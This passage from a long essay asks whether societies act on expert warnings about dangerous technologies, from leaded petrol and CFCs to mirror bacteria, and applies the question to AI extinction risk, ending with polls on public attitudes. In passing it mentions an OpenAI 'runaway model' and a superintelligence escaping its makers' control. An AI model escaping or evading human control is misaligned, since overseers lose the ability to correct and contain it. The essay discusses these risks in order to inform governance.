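| The warning is wrong | 15 | 135 |

In this imaginary world, people act on 60% of the correct warnings and only 10% of the mistaken ones, which is a fairly good record. But a book about correct warnings that people ignored would draw all its cases from the 20 at the top right. A reader who took those cases as typical would conclude that warnings are always right and that people never act on them.

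It is hard to correct this by also collecting the other cases. If a warning stops a technology before anyone builds it, there are no victims to count, and often nobody can find out whether the warning was right. Historians also have less reason to write about a disaster that did not happen. The fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere is an exception, because later calculations settled the question. In 1979 two American physicists worked out that even igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as the sea contains.

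The agency also looked for false alarms, meaning precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. For the first volume, its editors asked industry for examples but received none that they considered suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 alleged cases but accepted only four as false alarms. In about a third of the 88, the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

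The figures don't quite support so broad a conclusion. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected danger did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong and frightened many British parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. The four cases therefore show how often governments regulate a danger that later proves unreal, not how often warnings are wrong. A strict ban can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would show it was unnecessary.

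One of the four accepted cases shows that a government can respond quickly when conditions are right. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme caused some deaths.

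These officials were very willing to act on a small probability of disaster. But they had seen influenza kill about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968, when most of the vaccine came too late, and their remedy was a product that manufacturers could sell. People who warn about AI have neither advantage, because no one has lived through an AI catastrophe and the remedy they ask for would cost powerful companies a great deal.

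Collections of ignored warnings also can't include a correct warning of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. The absence of such a case is therefore not very reassuring.

### Risks to other people

Unlike a gambler, who risks his own money, the people who made the decisions in all three main cases put most of the danger on others. Oil and car executives did not work in the lead plants, American leaders did not live in Hiroshima, and most of those who profited from coal and oil in the last century won't be alive for the worst of the warming. Someone can accept danger for other people while being very careful about his own safety, so indifference to strangers, or just distance from them, explains such decisions at least as well as daring does.

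A constant human trait also can't explain why the results varied so much. Britain gave up a useful chemical in the middle of a war after 12 deaths, while American companies kept selling leaded petrol for six decades after a similar number of deaths. The United States stopped selling it 35 years before Algeria did. Laws, prices, independent research and the political strength of the victims did differ between these cases.

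This weakens the risk-taking argument, but its implications for AI depend on the harm. If AI threatens everyone, the heads of the companies and their families are in danger too, so the indifference that helps to explain leaded petrol should influence them less once they believe the warning. The leaded petrol pattern fits AI much better for lesser harms, such as fraud or the loss of other people's jobs, because the companies can keep the gains while others bear the losses.

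It would also be wrong to say that the warnings had no effect. People eventually acted on all three, but very late:

| Technology | Clear warning from experts | First lasting legal limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1922 | 1973, federal rules to reduce lead | 51 years |
| Atomic weapons | 1945 | 1963, treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water | 18 years |
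| Fossil fuels | 1965 | 1997, first binding national targets for emissions | 32 years |

The choice of dates is debatable, but no reasonable choice would make the delays short. None of these limits removed the danger. Countries still have thousands of nuclear weapons, and the 1997 targets applied only to richer countries.

Delay did harm even when action eventually came. UNEP estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. If that is roughly right for recent decades, finishing ten years earlier would have prevented about 12 million premature deaths. The shortest delay in the table, 18 years, is longer than the decade to which Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction from AI applied. A society that takes 20 years to act on expert warnings would eventually phase out leaded petrol, but it would act too late to prevent a disaster that arrives in ten.

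## Technologies that were held back

A list of dangerous technologies that people adopted leaves out the ones they turned down. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, collects examples of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Restraint here means a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that could have been pursued.

Nuclear weapons are probably his most important example. Governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them without producing a bomb. Nine countries have the bomb today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s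 DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

People had very different reasons for these decisions. Inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, the cause was cost or a quarrel between officials. Maas finds treaties, public pressure or real concern about risks in only a few cases. His survey is therefore good evidence that tempting technologies can go unbuilt, but weaker evidence that warnings stop them.

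He also argues that restraint looks rarer than it is, because people remember dangerous weapons and forget proposals that came to nothing. Suppose societies consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 40 and refuse 60, and historians write about 90% of the built ones but only 10% of the refused ones. The history books then contain 36 built technologies and six refused ones. A reader would conclude that societies refuse 14% of dangerous technologies, when the true figure is 60%. Even when historians remember a refusal, they may assume the technology would never have worked.

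### Temptations that people resisted

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year.

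She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Restraint does not always need a treaty. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it would do them no good. If AI were nearly certain to kill whoever built it, accurate information might be enough to stop people from building it. Few people are that pessimistic, but social norms can also spread from country to country without a central agreement.

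AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects a narrower kind of case in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, people could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of ethical concerns or harm to others. This is a hard test to meet. The makers of leaded petrol, for example, readily accepted harm to others.

Korzekwa (2023) discusses three technologies that were held back in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. The first is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. This might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, but scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even small experiments. The second is deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines, which might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner. Vaccine makers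 kept to the usual trials, largely because of medical ethics. The third is nuclear power, which many countries have restricted at great expense.

Korzekwa attributes part of this to how regulators are blamed. Officials get in trouble for approving something harmful, but rarely for blocking something useful. Politicians deciding whether to prepare for a pandemic have nearly the opposite incentive, since few voters thank them for preventing a disaster. Which incentive applies depends on whether people need permission before they go ahead, as drug companies do and AI developers mostly don't.

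He mainly doubts whether anyone in the three cases was really tempted. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but a company that already had more orders than it could fill might not have gained. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different species. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment.

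In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in pausing two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science* (2017), one kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the other added DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

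In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that one of them praised the field's "self denial and social responsibility in the face of strong intellectual temptation". The biologists argued about what to do with a "technically sweet" discovery before they went ahead, which is the reverse of what Oppenheimer described.

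Recombinant DNA research resumed soon after scientists paused it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) allowed most experiments if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These ranged from little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, for the least risky experiments, to airlocks, showers and filtered air for the riskiest. The participants put off a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and those on potentially harmful products in volumes over ten litres.

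Scientists also used weakened bacteria as a second barrier. American guidelines of 1976 required some experiments to use strains of which only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so even after a spill of that size about 10,000 would survive:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000

That is why the guidelines required physical barriers as well.

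Congress never turned these rules into law. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. As the fears faded, the NIH relaxed them. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that students at good high schools were doing them too.

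The biologists' pause shows that curious, ambitious people can stop when they believe a warning, even before anyone is hurt. It is a weaker precedent for giving something up permanently, because it lasted about seven months and the biologists expected to resume. They were also protecting themselves, since laboratory workers would have caught any new disease first. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Asilomar, adds that the biologists feared near-term dangers, which turned out to be practically nonexistent.

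The timing was also lucky, because heeding the warning five years later would have meant stopping an industry. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes a growing tension between safety and commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

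### CFCs and the ozone layer

An established industry was already selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. They were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light and the skin cancer it causes.

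The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed the predicted loss of ozone. Other uses continued to grow. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It first required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments phased them out almost completely. Every country has now joined the protocol.

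Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Agreement was easier because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes.

The economics were also unusually favourable. American officials estimated that the original cuts in CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if others joined. Acting alone would have been worth about 65 times what it cost, so the United States did best by cutting CFCs whether or not its rivals did. Most cuts in carbon dioxide are different, because the country making them pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit.

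The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which made it harder to profit from staying out. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating could be detected by measuring gases in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell again.

### Edited babies

Editing the genes of an embryo could prevent some inherited diseases, but a mistake would pass to the child's descendants. *Trust in Science* compares the early debate about embryo editing to the one before Asilomar, because both times scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on some uses, and then held a larger conference.

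This time the Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the call. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Many laboratories could have done this and had chosen not to, so it is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. He was also much like the explorer in the risk-taking argument, because he apparently hoped to be first.

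The aftermath fits that argument less well. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists that included Paul Berg called for a global moratorium. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and a survey published in 2020 found that about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive, and that they held back without needing an explicit agreement.

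The restraint may be easier than it looks, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. It may also not last. In 2025 start-ups in the United States began raising money for research on embryo editing, while several scientific organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

The law could punish He Jiankui because society survived his violation of the ban on creating gene-edited babies. The editing endangered the girls and perhaps their descendants, but one violation did not defeat the ban's purpose. If a single AI system could cause extinction, a rule that deterred every developer except one would fail.

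### Mirror bacteria

The closest precedent for warnings about superintelligence is a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life builds its DNA from only one form and its proteins from only one form. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) both describe the warning. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to fight mirror bacteria properly, because they recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary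 bacteria might not recognise them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, animals and crops.

Mirror bacteria might have trouble finding food, since much of what other organisms produce would have the wrong shape. However, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) explains that some bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on compounds that have no left or right form, and others on simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide.

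Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China still funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several signatories of the 2024 warning had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. They don't believe anyone is actively pursuing mirror bacteria now.

This is direct evidence against the second premise, that the urge to go ahead persists after a credible warning. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits of mirror life beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. If the risk-taking argument were right about how hard those motives are to resist, they should have kept the research going.

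Institutions responded quickly for a danger that may be decades away:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The British government holds an expert roundtable on the risks |
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 experts at a meeting held 50 years after Asilomar say that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| June 2025 | Scientists discuss the dangers and possible rules at the Institut Pasteur in Paris |
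| October 2025 | The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by stronger government action |
| February 2026 | The World Health Organization publishes its guidance |
| March 2026 | The United Nations' scientific advisory board warns that the ability to develop mirror life is growing |

The UK government's *Mirror life* and Carnegie Endowment (2025) document two of these steps. ECOticias reports the February and June 2025 meetings, and also that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The United Nations University (UNU) has published the advisory board's recommendation that governments set policy well before mirror life becomes feasible.

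None of this is a binding ban. In July 2026 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady still called a voluntary global moratorium a sensible first step, while others were considering a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention or limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), which RAND published in November, put mirror life perhaps 10 to 30 years away and described the policy discussions as still emerging.

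The scientists also held back although not all experts agreed about the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence on immune systems is not strong. Some short mirror proteins provoke strong immune responses in animals, and several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant germs to be more dangerous than mirror cells.

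Scientists gave up little by not making mirror bacteria, though. If the gain from making one is a thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe, going ahead does more harm than good on average when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the gain is a tenth of the loss, as some people might say of AI, the chance has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A reasonable person could therefore refuse to build a mirror bacterium and still work on AI.

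The useful and dangerous products are also easier to separate. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, says that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that the opposite is true of mirror bacteria. But scientists disagree about where to stop. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could help companies make drugs, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell, and some scientists think nobody should build one.

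Oehm wants a wide margin, because "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". He warns that research is already eroding some of the possible lines. A wide margin is harder to set with AI, because a line drawn well short of superintelligence might forbid products that companies already sell.

### Restraint after accidents

All of these examples began with scientists' warnings, but an accident can sometimes do more than a warning. Cappelen and colleagues think that a series of AI accidents, often called warning shots, could convince people that a ban was necessary and show governments exactly which ability to prohibit.

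They point out that small accidents are likely but change little, while a very large one would change a lot but may never happen. Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off:

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Large | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Enormous | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Given these figures, the best hope of an accident leading to a ban is a medium-sized disaster, which is an unpleasant thing to rely on. AI would also have to be the clear cause. If people can blame a careless employee, or a fault that the developer can easily fix, they will probably ask for a repair instead of a ban. OpenAI's runaway model was a weaker warning because people could blame the company for switching off the usual safeguards.

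Cappelen and colleagues say the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but it probably only hastened the end of a technology that aeroplanes were about to replace. The German airship caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. Britain had already given up large airships after one of its own crashed in 1930, and the American navy had lost three in crashes by 1935. Aeroplanes were improving quickly and began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939.

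Their other main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They write that nobody has since built a nuclear power plant in the United States from scratch. This is true only if it refers to plants on entirely new sites, because two new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, now stand beside two older ones in Georgia. Construction of the new reactors began in 2013, and they entered service in July 2023 and April 2024.

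The two Vogtle reactors were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, so they don't show that the country got over its caution completely. The accident at Three Mile Island worsened a decline that had already begun, so it can't be the whole explanation for the long gap. Korzekwa reports that American construction costs, which had been falling, began to rise around 1970, and that utilities were postponing most of their planned reactors by 1975.

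Public reactions to accidents are also hard to steer. Korzekwa thinks the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Opponents still cite such accidents decades later, perhaps because the accidents changed their minds or because a memorable example helps them argue for what they already believed.

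### Cheap sacrifices and secret cheating

A sceptic could say the record shows only that people give up dangerous technologies when they have little need for them. Aeroplanes were a substitute for airships, as embryo testing is for embryo editing and coal and gas are for nuclear power. Several of the abandoned weapons on Maas's list were expensive or pointless.

There is a lot of truth in this, but warnings can help to produce the substitute that later makes restraint cheap. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives to CFCs around 1980, when it no longer expected strict limits, and resumed it when limits became likely again. A substitute is not enough by itself, however, since oil companies had alternatives to lead and sold leaded petrol anyway.

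The Soviet Union is a more serious problem for optimists. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet government had signed it and was one of its official guardians. Around the same time, it was secretly expanding its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them used the new genetic techniques to make deadly bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to stop.

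In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend Asilomar, because he would have helped the participants understand the threat from such weapons.

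The convention has never had a system of inspection. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, nevertheless consider it a success, because there is no documented case of one country attacking another with a biological weapon in the 50 years since. The ban may have helped prevent the use of these weapons, but it did not stop a determined government from making them. This matters for AI because making a superintelligence might be enough to cause the catastrophe if it could escape its makers' control.

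Soviet scientists could hide their work in ordinary-looking laboratories, whereas nobody can easily hide a huge data centre. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

### What the successes had in common

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI, including Asilomar. Private actors were more likely to restrain themselves when the risk was salient, the field was small, and the government looked ready to step in if they did nothing. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helped. Respected scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, support restraint in AI, but the field is no longer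 small.

Maas lists further features that helped countries to hold back on their own, including long development with uncertain benefits, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all, and that it also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. After his survey, he is less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic.

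| Feature | Where it helped | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Few organisations able to go ahead | CFCs, mirror bacteria | Yes, for the most advanced systems |
| Danger to the people who decide | Recombinant DNA, CFCs, mirror bacteria | Yes, if the warnings of extinction are right |
| Little profit along the way | Recombinant DNA, mirror bacteria | No |
| One body that controls money or permission | Recombinant DNA, medical trials | No |
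| An acceptable substitute | CFCs, embryo editing | Partly, since narrow AI could provide some of the benefits |
| A clear line | CFCs, embryo editing | No, although a limit on computing power could serve as one |
| A way to catch cheats | CFCs | Partly, since data centres are visible but their work is not |

AI could still gain some of the missing features. Governments could require a licence for large training runs, which would create the gatekeeper that AI lacks, and better monitoring of chips would make cheating easier to catch. Governments would find it harder to take away the profits, which have grown a great deal since Maas wrote in 2022.

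Restraint might also need to be more successful for AI than it was for any of these technologies. Korzekwa notes that someone who worries about nuclear waste probably considers two power plants about twice as bad as one, so preventing half of the plants does half the good. If one AI system could endanger everyone, restraining AI only as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough.

That standard applies to a permanent ban. A delay can be useful even if it doesn't last, and Grace complains that people tend to treat any temporary pause as worthless. The recombinant DNA pause lasted only about seven months, and biologists used the time to agree on precautions. Within about two years of Berg's letter, weakened bacteria were available and a funding agency was ready to enforce the rules.

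## How the public, companies and governments have responded to AI warnings

In 1974, biologists paused some of their research after a single letter. AI researchers have published several comparable appeals since 2023, but the leading companies have kept developing AI. The warnings have failed with voters, company heads and politicians, at a different step for each group. Most of the evidence is American, as are most of the leading companies.

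### What the public has heard and believes

Warnings about AI reached a wide audience in September 2026, when CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, by the blog SmarterArticles (2026). In a POLITICO poll a few days later, about half of American adults said the AI leaders who give such warnings really believe them.

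Public belief in AI warnings is harder to measure. In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future, including 20% who thought it very likely (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025).

Poll results in 2026 varied widely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that found much less belief in extinction, while the POLITICO poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both found more concern.

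| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

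Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could call that a moderate risk and say they are concerned, but they wouldn't call extinction likely. SmarterArticles is also too quick to conclude that the September warnings increased belief. The POLITICO figure is ten points above the Yahoo/YouGov one, but the pollsters asked different questions.

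Many of these beliefs also seem loosely held. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least

61% + 63% − 100% = 24%

must have said that both were likely, which is hard to make sense of. The results for these questions also have no "not sure" category, although those for most other questions in the survey do, so some people may have been guessing.

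Experts who reject the warnings mostly do so because they expect a different outcome. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests reached on a popular podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who thinks people can manage the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If optimists simply liked the gamble, some might be expected to defend it as one, though people may not give their real reasons on a podcast.

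### What a warning does to opinion

Experiments can test whether warnings cause people to worry, which polls can't do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how dramatic the writing was.

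The headlines about extinction changed people's minds a little. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's rating of how capable AI was of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 (about 6% of the scale's length) in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, or about 3%, and chance could explain it after correction for the number of tests.

They also asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened. People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of AI's present harms, which looks a lot like the scope neglect in the experiment with the drowning birds. The scale may exaggerate the effect, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 can rate the end of humanity only two points higher, but people were free to give misinformation a much lower score.

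The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. This is somewhat reassuring for critics like Philip Ball, who fear that such warnings distract from those harms. However, reading five headlines once is very different from reading years of news coverage.

A longer argument may have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median survey respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development at 50% before the event and 70% after it. Respondents who already knew the subject well changed their views less. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who go to a talk about AI and extinction are not typical, as the initial 50% shows. Without a comparison group that heard a different talk, it is also difficult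 to say how much of the change would last.

Both studies suggest that warnings can change beliefs. Neither tells us whether anyone went on to do something about it.

### What people want done

Very few people believe the warnings and still want AI to advance as fast or faster, as they would if they liked the gamble. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the new warnings, the figures were 64% and 8% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two surveys offered slightly different answer choices, so they can't show exactly how opinion changed, but most of the desire for a slower pace clearly predated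 September.

Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered more choices, found that 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

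People who see a danger and still want to go ahead do exist. In the POLITICO poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, against 31% who preferred to carry on. Even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw the risk, at least

63% − 48% = 15%

of adults saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose a pause. Some of them may enjoy risk. Others may expect great benefits, fear that China would get ahead, or simply have had no opinion about a pause.

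Most voters do not seem very worried about the AI race with China. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

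Groups that campaign for regulation get similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe. Campaigners choose their questions carefully, so their exact figures deserve some suspicion, but pollsters with no stake in the outcome also find that most people want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of American adults, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

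In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In the Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. But 37% chose the middle answer, so many people may not feel strongly either way.

### Votes, protests and chatbots

People can want something without caring enough to vote for it. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought AI extinction likely, and 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI. That leaves only about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction:

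2% ÷ 27% ≈ 7%

About 5% of everyone else (4% ÷ 73%) named AI. These shares are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as an important issue.

This fits the idea that people are numb to very large disasters, but it also fits a more practical explanation, that worried voters had no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

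Public Citizen, a group that supports regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 76% of voters would prefer a candidate who wants to regulate AI. That preference is easy to state when nothing else is at stake. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections, but the newsletter Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well. These results may matter more than the votes themselves if they make politicians less afraid of the industry's money.

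Few people have protested. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in what PauseAI, one of the organisers, called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles finds it puzzling that the crowd was so small when polls show such widespread fear. It also notes that Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries didn't include AI among its 16 categories. But Gallup wrote the list, so AI's absence is better evidence of what Gallup expected than of what people would have chosen.

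Worry hasn't kept people away from AI products either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 68% of Americans used AI in their personal lives in August 2026, up from 45% in late 2024. Over the same period, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of daily users. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots said they had found them helpful.

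People can sincerely tell pollsters that they worry about AI and still use it. AI companies have more than a billion users, so one person who stops using a chatbot loses something helpful without making humanity noticeably safer. The same reasoning keeps companies in a race. Continued use is therefore weak evidence about whether people believe the warnings, and even weaker evidence about whether they like danger.

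### What the companies promised

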